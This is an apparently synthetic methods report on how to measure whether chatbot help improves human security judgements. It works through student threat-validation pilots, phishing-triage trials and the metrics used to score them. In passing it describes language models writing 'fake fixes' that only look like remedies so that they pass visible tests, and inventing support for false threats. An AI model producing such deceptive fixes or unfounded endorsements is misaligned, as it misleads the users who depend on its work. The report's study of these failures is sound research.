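# Measuring whether AI assistance improves human judgement in security analysis: how to design, run and read the studies

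## What these studies ask, and the background needed

Security analysts judge whether something endangers a computer system. For example, they may decide whether an attack on a planned product could work, or whether an email that an employee found suspicious is a fraud. Many analysts now ask a language model first. A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, using patterns in a very large body of existing writing. The text a user types into it is called the prompt. Researchers have begun to run experiments to test whether people who consult a language model judge better than people who do not.

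One judgement from these experiments concerns GitHub, a website where software teams store and edit code. The store for a single project is a repository. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, describe an attacker who has no account and no special rights, but who can reach a team's repository over the internet. This attacker submits code of their own, as the first step towards something worse, such as switching off the system's logs. Could that happen? Mbaka and Tuma's answer is no. They invented the threat, and they give a reason why it fails: GitHub lets owners set branch protection rules, and where those rules are in force an outsider cannot submit code. (The answer leans on the rules being in force, so the case is fair only if participants can tell that they are.)

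Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot about this threat, reads its reply and answers "not real". The answer is right, but it is very weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because the analyst may have already known about branch protection. On the next threat, a real one, the same chatbot might talk the analyst out of a correct answer. To show that the chatbot improves decisions, a researcher needs many cases with answers fixed in advance (the ground truth) and a count of the mistakes in both directions. The researcher also needs to know how well similar people do on those cases without the chatbot.

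### The kinds of judgement

The task in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment is threat validation, a late step in threat analysis. In threat analysis, a team looks for ways someone could attack a system, often before anyone has built it. The team starts from a data flow diagram, a drawing of how information moves through the system. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five kinds of element: processes, such as a web service; data stores, such as a database; external entities outside the team's control, such as users; data flows between these; and trust boundaries, which mark where data crosses between zones of trust. Each diagram in the experiment had six processes, three data stores, one external entity and 16 flows.

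The team then checks each element of the diagram against a checklist, usually STRIDE, which is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, and the examples apply them to a code repository.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity | Logging in with a developer's stolen password |
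| Tampering | Changing data maliciously | Altering code on its way to the server |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Deleting a file where no log records who did it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | Reading a private repository |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Flooding the server so that developers cannot save work |
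| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Turning permission to read into permission to write |

Not every category fits every element. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), matching categories to elements makes the method systematic, though it can miss threats that arise only when components interact. The result is a list of possible threats, some of them far-fetched. The method has no rule for deciding when the list is finished, and Mbaka and Tuma describe practitioners rereading the documents to reassure themselves that each threat is feasible and that they have overlooked nothing. A chatbot could plausibly save time here, but it could also give confident reasons for keeping threats that should be discarded.

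Other analysts watch systems that are already running. They work in a security operations centre (SOC), which *To SOC or not to SOC?* (David S, 2023) describes for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Software gathers logs from across an organisation, checks them against rules and raises alerts. At the first stage, an analyst either closes an alert or passes it up for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) puts the volume at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed break-ins. The same centres sort emails that employees have reported as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial of this task, in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails as malicious or not.

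A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit. Analysts have to find it and then repair it without breaking what the program is supposed to do. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment that covers both tasks. Participants get 30 minutes with a flawed Python program, without being told what the flaw is or where it is. They may run a set of visible tests as often as they like. After they submit, hidden tests try attacks that the visible tests did not include, because a repair can pass every visible test and still leave the flaw exploitable. Biolo and colleagues call this a fake fix. It can come from a person hard-coding the output a test expects, or from a language model writing code that only looks like the usual remedy.

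Reverse engineering is the slowest of these jobs. Malware and commercial software usually arrive as binaries, which are programs in machine-readable form, without the source code, and the analyst must work out what the program does. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque and colleagues watched 24 novices and 24 experts do this for over 109 hours in total, on two programs written as puzzles. One was an encrypted file manager in which a chain of weaknesses led to a secret file. They scored this open-ended work by marking each participant's written explanation yes or no on seven points of understanding.

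### Right and wrong answers

A yes/no judgement has four possible outcomes. The invented counts below show them for two analysts, one working alone and one with a chatbot. Each judges ten threats, five real and five fabricated, the mix Mbaka and Tuma used for each of their two systems.

| Outcome | What the analyst did | Alone | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Called a real threat real | 4 | 5 |
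| False negative | Called a real threat harmless | 1 | 0 |
| False positive | Called a fabricated threat real | 2 | 3 |
| True negative | Called a fabricated threat harmless | 3 | 2 |

Both analysts got seven of the ten right. The first found four of the five real threats and the second found all five, so recall, the share of real threats found, rose from 80% to 100%. But precision, the share of reported threats that were real, fell from 67% (four of six) to 63% (five of eight). Whether the second result is better depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with a false alarm.

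Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are real problems. In the example the base rate is 50%. Suppose the first analyst instead reviews 100 threats of which only five are real, and still finds four in five real threats and wrongly accepts two in five fabricated ones. That gives four true positives and 38 false positives, so precision falls from 67% to about 10% although the analyst's skill has not changed. Real work is closer to this second case. When Bono drew 93 reported emails at random from live operations, 11 were malicious, or about 12%, and the experiment raised the share to 20%. The share of real problems is far smaller among automated alerts.

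### Why the model's own score is not the answer

Developers usually measure a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers by itself. On one collection of alerts in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 scored 98%, recognising 48 of 50 real attacks and all 50 false alarms. Half of those alerts were real attacks, a proportion very different from what analysts see at work. This report is about the judgement of the person reading the model's output, which even a perfectly realistic benchmark would not measure.

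Bono's trial shows how much those two things can differ. Some of the analysts could see an AI tool's verdicts, which affected their work in ways that no benchmark score for the tool would have predicted. When the tool correctly flagged malicious emails, these analysts still called 12% of them harmless, compared with 18% for analysts without the tool. That six-percentage-point improvement is small enough to be chance. Bono had also switched the tool's verdict on other malicious emails to "not malicious". Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. Analysts with the tool also spent 53% more time on each malicious email, but roughly the same time on the whole queue.

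The widest gap on record between how well models do alone and how well people do with their help comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong. Three language models, given the full description, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They also did worse than a control group who used their usual methods at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

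The transcripts show that accuracy was lost at two steps. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Second, when the model suggested a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The participants were members of the public using models from 2024, and a trained analyst who can paste a whole alert into the prompt should lose less at the first step. Bono's analysts also lost accuracy at the second step, when they overruled correct verdicts. But human involvement does not always reduce performance. On one test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models outscored the best model working alone.

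### What random assignment achieves

The relevant comparison is between an analyst with the AI and the same analyst without it. Nobody can observe both on the same threat, because an analyst can judge it for the first time only once. Comparing analysts who already use a chatbot with colleagues who don't can be misleading, because the users chose to use it. They may be more motivated or have easier cases, and either difference would make the chatbot look helpful even if it had no effect.

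Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide which participants get the AI (the AI group) and which do not (the control group). Because the draw does not depend on skill, experience or enthusiasm, the groups will on average be alike in these traits and in those nobody thought to measure. Any later difference in their judgements then comes either from the AI or from chance, and researchers can estimate statistically how large a difference chance alone would produce. With only a handful of participants, that difference can be very large, since a single expert may shift a group's results. Randomisation makes the groups comparable only at the start of a study. If members of the control group open ChatGPT in another window, the study no longer compares AI with no AI.

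Researchers often call such experiments uplift studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies, Paskov, Wei and colleagues use the term but concede that it is a misnomer, because some studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for the same reason. Here uplift means the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, and it can be zero or negative. The guidelines also call for reports of uplift to specify the people, the task, the AI system, the outcome, the size of the change, the comparison and the period, most of which are missing from a claim such as "AI makes analysts 20% better".

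### Four ways to be wrong

The guidelines group the ways a study can fail to support its claim under headings that social scientists have long used. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, such as sound judgement about threats rather than speed or fluent explanations. Internal validity is the degree to which the AI, rather than some other difference between the groups, caused the result. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, tasks, workplaces and AI systems. Statistical validity (in full, statistical conclusion validity) is the degree to which there is enough data, and sound enough analysis, to support the claim.

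Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A flawless randomised trial with a badly chosen score gives "a credible answer to the wrong question", in the words of the guidelines.

External validity is particularly difficult here because the AI keeps changing. Mbaka and Tuma gave their participants ChatGPT-3.5. The reverse-engineering study by Basque and colleagues appeared in 2026 but used GPT-4o by default, according to the survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025). Biolo and colleagues ran their 2026 pilot with the smaller GPT-4o mini. All of these models are well behind those of December 2026. Experiments with people are slow to organise, and repeating one for a newer model means recruiting new participants.

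Reverse engineering shows most clearly how much this matters. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the two programs from Basque and colleagues' study to AI systems working without a human. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts on the seven-point scale. An estimate of how much GPT-4o helped a novice with those programs is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. The novice might still not do as well as the model, for the reasons seen with Bono's and Bean's participants, and only another experiment with people would settle the question. The design has lasted much better than the effect size, since Doria and colleagues could reuse the programs, the seven questions and the earlier participants' written answers unchanged.

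## Deciding what counts as better judgement

Before recruiting anyone, researchers have to decide which score will show whether the AI helped, because the choice can determine the result. In Mbaka and Tuma's first trial of threat validation, students with ChatGPT did better than students without it on one common score, worse on another and the same on a third, all calculated from the same answers.

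### A pilot with 41 students

Mbaka and Tuma published this trial as a pilot inside a registered report, a study plan that researchers submit before collecting the main data. They wanted to know how much material an analyst needs to validate threats, so they varied two aids, the system's data flow diagram and ChatGPT-3.5. Survey software randomly assigned 41 computer science master's students to four groups of about ten. Group A had both aids, group B only the diagram, group C only ChatGPT and group D neither. Everyone had a written description of each system.

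The students first had four and a half hours of training: a two-hour lecture on threat modelling, two hours on STRIDE, diagrams and the systems they would encounter, and a half-hour walk-through of the task. For groups A and C, the walk-through included an example of how to prompt the model. Most students knew something of the technology, and 25 had used GitHub in a job or internship. They were less familiar with security, and 22 described themselves as new to secure design.

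Each student worked through two scenarios in random order, the GitHub repository update and the deployment of a pod on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is a system that runs software across many machines, and a pod is the smallest unit of software it manages. Each scenario came with ten threats, five real and five fabricated. Each threat had a description, the assumptions behind it, its STRIDE category and the part of the system it affected. Students selected the threats they thought were realistic and wrote a short justification for each one. Any threat they did not select counted as judged fabricated.

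Mbaka and Tuma gave groups A and C the text of each threat to paste into ChatGPT and asked them to write the request for help themselves. The students could prompt as freely as they would at work, but all 21 took the first advice ChatGPT generated.

The first two columns of figures below are the group means that Mbaka and Tuma report. The other columns are calculated from them.

| Group | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Fabricated threats accepted (of 10) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
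|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 | 54% | 52% | 81% | 0.64 |
| B: diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% | 63% | 60% | 0.62 |
| C: ChatGPT only | 9.4 | 4.7 | 74% | 67% | 94% | 0.78 |
| D: neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 72% | 70% | 74% | 0.72 |

Mbaka and Tuma expected that people who trusted the model's first advice would accept more fabricated threats, and the pilot fits that expectation. They conclude that ChatGPT may help novices avoid overlooking threats (recall) but not avoid false alarms (precision). Their conclusion is fair, but it leaves open whether the students with ChatGPT judged threats better or were only more willing to accept them, since either would raise recall.

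### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that match the ground truth. Group C accepted 9.4 of the ten real threats and correctly left out 5.3 of the ten fabricated ones, so it got 14.7 out of 20 right, or 74%. Accuracy is the easiest score to explain, and with equal numbers of real and fabricated cases, a person who guesses will get about half right. But it doesn't show how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms.

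Security researchers often prefer F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In counts, F1 is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are true positives, false positives and false negatives. For group C that is 18.8 ÷ (18.8 + 4.7 + 0.6), or 0.78. The formula omits true negatives, so a participant gets no direct credit for recognising that a threat is harmless. This is a serious omission when half the task is to reject false threats. A student who selected all 20 threats without reading them would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the averages of both group A and group B.

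F1 also gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight in the denominator, regardless of how much harm each does in practice. The F2 variant counts each miss as heavily as four false alarms. It suits work where misses are worse, but it also leaves out the true negatives, and the student who selects everything scores even higher on it than on F1.

A model working alone can also have a high F1 and still raise many false alarms. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) had four language models assess 384 known vulnerabilities, using twelve prompt styles and more than 165,000 queries. The models judged four aspects of each vulnerability, and a decision tree turned those judgements into a recommendation on how urgently to act. Gemini reached an F1 of 0.79 on one aspect, whether attackers were already exploiting the flaw. In the final recommendations, all four models made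 more false positives than false negatives, and for every model except Gemini, false positives outnumbered correct recommendations. Gemini made about 22,200 correct recommendations and 11,900 false positives. The study used small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the rates will not carry over to current systems.

### Telling skill from leaning

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes/no judgements, separates two things that F1 and accuracy mix together: how well a person can distinguish real threats from fabricated ones, and how readily they answer "real". In this theory, each case gives the person some impression of how threatening it is. Real threats give a stronger impression on average, but some fabricated threats seem worse than some real ones. The person picks a cut-off and says "real" to everything above it.

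Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from real threats and the average impression from fabricated ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A person can move the cut-off by deciding to be more cautious, but can raise d′ only by getting better at telling real threats from fabricated ones.

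Both come from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of real threats accepted (the same thing as recall), and the false-alarm rate is the share of fabricated threats accepted. The function z turns each proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

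Group C has a hit rate of 0.94 and a false-alarm rate of 0.47. The z values are 1.55 and −0.08, so d′ is 1.63 and c is −0.74.

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: diagram and ChatGPT | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.23 | −0.76 |
| B: diagram only | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| C: ChatGPT only | 0.94 | 0.47 | 1.63 | −0.74 |
| D: neither | 0.74 | 0.31 | 1.14 | −0.07 |

A d′ of zero means that a person cannot tell real threats from fabricated ones. If students were shown one real and one fabricated threat side by side and asked which was real, then under the theory's assumptions a student with group C's d′ would choose correctly 88% of the time, one with group D's 79%, and one with group A's only 57%.

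The two groups without ChatGPT barely leaned either way, while both groups with ChatGPT leaned clearly towards "real", by nearly the same amount. Sensitivity was higher with ChatGPT among students without the diagram (1.63 against 1.14), but lower among students with the diagram (0.23 against 0.64).

Averaging over the diagram leads to three different conclusions, with A and C representing work with ChatGPT and B and D representing work without it.

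| | With ChatGPT (A and C) | Without ChatGPT (B and D) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.875 | 0.67 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.605 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| d′ | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| c | −0.71 | 0.00 |

ChatGPT raised students' F1 scores, slightly lowered their accuracy, and made no difference to d′, which measures how well they told real threats from fabricated ones. It did change how often they accepted a threat. A researcher who chose among these scores after seeing the data could report any of the three results in good faith. Mbaka and Tuma's plan for the main study does not rule this out, because it lists the four counts of right and wrong answers and proposes to test for a difference in performance against the ground truth, but does not name the one score that will decide the result.

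The leaning lowers accuracy even where sensitivity improves. With equal numbers of real and fabricated threats, a person with group C's d′ and no leaning would get about 79% right, whereas group C got 74%. Better instructions, such as telling students that about half of the threats were false, might recover the difference without any change to the AI. Readers can see this only if a study reports d′ and c separately.

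The reason students with ChatGPT accepted more threats is harder to establish. Mbaka and Tuma suspect that the model invented support for threats that did not exist, and they point to earlier work in which chatbots endorsed popular misconceptions about security. Al Haddad and colleagues found that models working alone also tended to overstate risk. A more mundane explanation may be the answer sheet, which required students to justify every threat they selected but none of those they left out. Marking a threat as real therefore took more effort, but ChatGPT could supply the justification, which removed much of that effort for groups A and C. Requiring a sentence of explanation for both answers would remove the problem.

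### How far to trust the pilot

All these values of d′ and c are rough because they come from group averages. The proper method is to compute them for each participant and then compare the groups. When people in a group use different cut-offs, a d′ calculated from the averages is generally too low.

Working person by person creates a problem, because a student who accepts all ten real threats has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. This must have happened often in group C, since a mean of 9.4 out of 10 requires at least about four students in ten to have a perfect score. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of real threats, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11 and z becomes 1.69. Researchers should choose the correction in advance and, better still, use enough hard cases that few people need it.

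Chance may also explain some of these results. If each group had ten students and every judgement was independent, the 95% interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) for ChatGPT's effect on d′ would run from −0.1 to 1.1 without the diagram and from −0.9 to 0.1 with it. Both ranges include zero. The corresponding ranges for the shift in c are −1.0 to −0.4 and −1.1 to −0.6, which both exclude zero. The true ranges are wider because the judgements are not independent: some students say "real" to nearly everything, and one misleading reply from ChatGPT may affect a whole group. Even so, the evidence for the shift towards answering "real" is stronger than the evidence for an effect on d′.

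The diagram offers a check on this. In the pilot, students with only the diagram had a d′ of 0.64, compared with 1.14 for students with nothing. That gap is as large as the apparent benefit of ChatGPT in group C. But *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that diagrams had no significant effect on the ability of 98 students in two countries to validate threats. The comparison is not exact, because those students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. Most likely, a gap of half a unit of d′ can easily arise by chance between groups of ten, and that applies to ChatGPT's gap as much as to the diagram's. Mbaka and Tuma themselves treated the diagram as making no major difference, although their test for true positives favoured the students without it, with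 a p-value of 0.048, just inside the usual threshold for significance.

Several features of the pilot limit what anyone can learn from it about the AI:

- Mbaka and Tuma recorded the conversation with ChatGPT only for threats that a student marked as real. When a student missed a real threat, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT had dismissed it or the student had overruled good advice. Nor is there any record of the times ChatGPT correctly persuaded a student to reject a fabricated threat.
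- The instructions asked for threats that were realistic, in the sense of likely to occur, while the ground truth separated feasible threats from false ones. A student could reasonably leave out a feasible attack as too unlikely, and would then score a miss.
- Only 29 of the 41 students agreed that they had a good understanding of the task.
- A current model would probably reject more of the fabricated threats than ChatGPT-3.5 did, and the leaning could shrink or vanish.

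Of the 21 students who used ChatGPT, 10 agreed that it was useful for the GitHub threats and 14 for the Kubernetes threats.

Mbaka and Tuma intended to follow the pilot with practitioners recruited through online platforms such as Upwork and Prolific. Results that may come from this follow-up are public only in outline, in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Mbaka's (2025) slides for a workshop talk in Venice. The slides summarise a four-group study called "Less is more". Having some material was no better than having none, and having more was no better than having some. Diagrams and language models were equivalent, apparently in how useful people found them. The slides do not specify the number of participants or whether they were practitioners, and they list the use of students in most of Mbaka's research as a limitation. They also omit the score behind the "no better" results.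 If it was a composite such as accuracy, these results would be compatible with the pilot's pattern of more hits and more false alarms.

The study is not listed in *Winnie Mbaka*, an online bibliography that runs to 2025. It may be part of the doctoral thesis *An Empirical Investigation into Human Judgments of Security Threats*, scheduled for defence on 7 September 2026 (Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *PhD defence W.B. Mbaka*, 2026). Until the study's numbers are available, there is no good evidence on whether practitioners with a chatbot would show the same leaning.

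### When real problems are rare

Half of the threats in the pilot were real, compared with 12% of the reported emails in Bono's live sample. The table below applies the hit and false-alarm rates of groups C and D to 100 cases at Bono's base rate, with 12 real and 88 harmless.

| | C: ChatGPT only | D: neither |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| Harmless cases called real | 41.4 | 27.3 |
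| Precision | 21% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 58% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Group C's precision at this base rate is 0.12 × 0.94 ÷ (0.12 × 0.94 + 0.88 × 0.47), or about 21%. Roughly four in five of the cases the group escalated would therefore be false alarms.

The ranking has also changed. In the pilot, group C was ahead of group D on both accuracy and F1, but here it is behind on both, although the students' rates are the same as before. This is because group C, which used ChatGPT, made more mistakes on harmless cases, and those now make up most of the work. Accuracy also becomes nearly useless, since someone who called all 100 cases harmless would be 88% accurate but miss all 12 cases that aren't.

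The base rate is even lower in other security work. Al Haddad and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers exploit only 2% to 7% of known vulnerabilities. Predicting whether attackers will exploit a flaw is a different task from judging whether a threat is feasible, but at a base rate of 5%, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 10% for group C and 11% for group D.

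Hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c do not depend on the base rate in this mechanical way, which is a strong reason to report them. Anyone with the hit rate and false-alarm rate can work out the precision to expect at their own workplace's base rate. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way when real threats are scarce, and they probably would not. An analyst who has closed 50 false alarms in a row comes to expect another and says "real" less readily. The recalculated precision is a reasonable first estimate, but only a study with a realistic mix of cases can confirm it.

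### What a mistake costs

Whether group C or group D did the better job still depends on the harm from each kind of error. If p is the base rate, the average cost of errors per case is:

cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Group C missed 6% of real threats and accepted 47% of fabricated ones, while group D missed 26% and accepted 31%. In 100 cases with 12 real threats, group C's way of working would therefore produce 2.4 fewer misses and 14.1 more false alarms than group D's. That is about six extra false alarms for each miss avoided, so group C's way of working is better if a miss does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm.

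The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. At the pilot's base rate of 50% it is only 0.8, so group C does better even if the two errors are equally bad. At 5% it is about 15. The case for ChatGPT is weaker among the students who had the diagram, because group A accepted so many fabricated threats. The break-even point for group A against group B is about 2 at the pilot's base rate and about 14 at 12%.

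A real ratio may be above or below such a figure, depending on the job. An analyst sorting reported emails loses a few minutes to a false alarm, while a missed fraud may let an attacker into the company, so a ratio in the hundreds is easy to defend. The ratio may be lower in threat analysis, because engineers can spend weeks defending against a false threat that an analyst has accepted, and a missed threat may still be found in later testing.

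Nobody knows precisely how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and researchers who invent a ratio can pick one that gives the conclusion they prefer. It is better to ask a few experienced analysts for a plausible range before the study begins, and to publish with the results the break-even ratio, at which analysts do equally well with and without AI assistance. Each security team can then draw its own conclusion, whether it thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm or 50 times as bad.

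Costs also determine how far a person ought to lean. Signal detection theory gives the best position for the cut-off as:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ p × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

If both errors are equally bad and half the cases are real, the logarithm is zero and the best policy is not to lean either way. From there, the best value of c falls below zero if misses are worse than false alarms, and rises above zero if real threats are rarer. Group C's value of −0.74 would be ideal in the pilot's mix if a miss were about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 12%, the same leaning would be ideal only if a miss were about 24 times as bad. A leaning towards "real" is therefore not a defect in itself, and some employers would want it.

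The pilot's published task instructions did not specify which error was worse, so each student had to guess. A chatbot may change that guess, for example by describing at length what an attacker could do. Researchers can reduce this noise by giving both groups the same short statement of how serious each error would be. If the AI group still leans further towards one error than the control group does, the AI is a more plausible cause.

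### Time, confidence and reasons

Some benefits of AI assistance would not affect whether answers are right or wrong. A study should measure such a benefit as a secondary outcome if it is a reason for using the tool or could change how readers interpret the main result.

Time meets both conditions in most security work, but Mbaka and Tuma's plan doesn't measure it. The plan includes only a question about whether the time allowed was enough, and 30 of the 41 students agreed that it was. A chatbot that left d′ unchanged and halved the time would be worth having. A tool can also slow people down, as with Bono's analysts, who spent longer on malicious emails when they had it. If an AI group is slower and more accurate, the extra care might explain the improvement, and a control group encouraged to take as long might match it. Software can log the time for each case, including the wait for the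 model's reply. A session average would mix time on real problems with time on harmless cases.

Confidence is worth recording where it affects how a case is handled. Many teams send doubtful cases to a senior colleague, so a wrong judgement does less damage when the analyst is unsure of it. Participants can state the probability that each threat is real, and researchers can score their answers with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, coded as 1 for a real threat and 0 for a fabricated one, so lower scores are better. Calling a fabricated threat 90% likely to be real scores 0.81, and calling it 60% likely scores 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

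Unlike yes/no answers, probabilities also show how a person would have done with a stricter or looser cut-off. A researcher can use them to calculate how often a participant rated a real threat higher than a fabricated one, which measures discrimination without relying on a single cut-off. Researchers can also use the ratings to test an assumption behind d′ that they can't check with yes/no answers, which is that impressions of real and fabricated threats are equally spread out.

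The quality of the reasons behind a judgement matters when somebody has to act on them. A developer who reads that an attacker could alter code on its way to the server needs to know how, or they may fix the wrong thing. A participant who is right for a bad reason will also probably be wrong on the next case of the same type. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, observe that evaluations of AI tools for threat modelling rely mostly on precision and recall, and ask what makes a threat description useful.

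However, participants' reasons are hard to compare between groups. A participant can paste in a language model's fluent explanation without understanding it, and a high mark then reflects the model's prose. Markers should not know which group an answer came from, though the style may give it away. They should mark specific content, such as whether the answer names the condition that makes the attack fail, which for the GitHub threat would be branch protection. A stricter test is to take the chatbot away and ask the participant to explain the decision again, which measures what they have understood.

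The exploratory study in *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) compares people with and without a language model on accuracy, how independently they decide and how much they rely on the model, and also gives them a questionnaire about psychological resilience. Measuring this many outcomes suits an early study meant to generate ideas. In a study meant to settle whether the AI helps, each additional outcome raises the risk of a false positive. If the AI has no real effect on any of five unrelated outcomes, the probability of at least one false positive at a 5% threshold is about 23%. Researchers should therefore name the outcome that decides the question in advance and label the rest as secondary.

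## Choosing the comparison groups

In Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, students whose only aid was ChatGPT judged 74% of threats correctly. Whether that is a good result depends on the comparison, which could be students with no aid, students with a search engine, or ChatGPT alone.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| People with the AI and people with no aid | Does the AI improve on unaided judgement? |
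| People with the AI and people with search, documentation or their usual tools | Does the AI add anything to what people would otherwise use? |
| People with the AI and the AI alone | Do people improve on the AI's own answers? |
| The AI alone and people alone | Which does better if an organisation can have only one? |

A control group with no aid is the easiest to arrange, but it usually makes the AI look most helpful. An analyst who wonders whether an outsider can submit code to a GitHub repository could look up branch protection in GitHub's documentation. If the control group isn't allowed to do so, the chatbot's measured benefit will include help that any reference work might have given. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group could search the web and outperformed the AI users. Without any sources, it might have done worse than they did.

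A security team deciding whether to adopt a chatbot should therefore care most about the second comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends giving both groups the same screen, with the AI features switched off for the control group. Otherwise the AI group may do better because of a tidier layout or extra training.

### Better than the person or better than the AI

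Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two claims that are easy to confuse. If H is the score of people alone, AI the score of the AI alone and HAI the score of people with the AI, then:

human augmentation: HAI > H

human–AI synergy: HAI > the larger of H and AI

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but it was still four points below the AI's own. In the same experiment, people classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust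 the AI.

Their paper is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures each difference with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as they do in most of the security judgements in this report. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, so the shortfall may have been fading.

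Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI above about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

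These averages cover very different tasks, and the smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Even so, the direction of the averages was the same in two almost entirely separate sets of studies. In a security study with a strong model and inexperienced participants, researchers should expect assisted participants to do clearly better than people alone but worse than the model alone.

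An organisation may still have good reason to keep people involved despite such a loss. It may need a person to take responsibility for the decision, or may value someone who catches rare but very serious mistakes, even if average accuracy is somewhat lower. The experiments may also have given people little chance to do well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. People find it hard to learn when to trust the AI without this feedback. Studies that provided it showed somewhat more synergy, though the evidence is tentative.

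Testing the AI alone costs very little compared with recruiting people. Researchers can run the same version of the model on the same cases with the same instructions, repeating the run several times because its answers vary. Without this test, they may report a large benefit from AI help and not notice that participants would have done even better by copying every AI answer.

### Separate groups

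The simplest design randomly assigns people to an AI group or a control group and has both groups judge the same cases. The control group never sees the AI, so its answers can't be influenced by anything learned from it. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes an experiment that used separate groups because a developer who has finished a task once can't repeat it as if it were new. The researchers had also found it very difficult to design even one suitable task.

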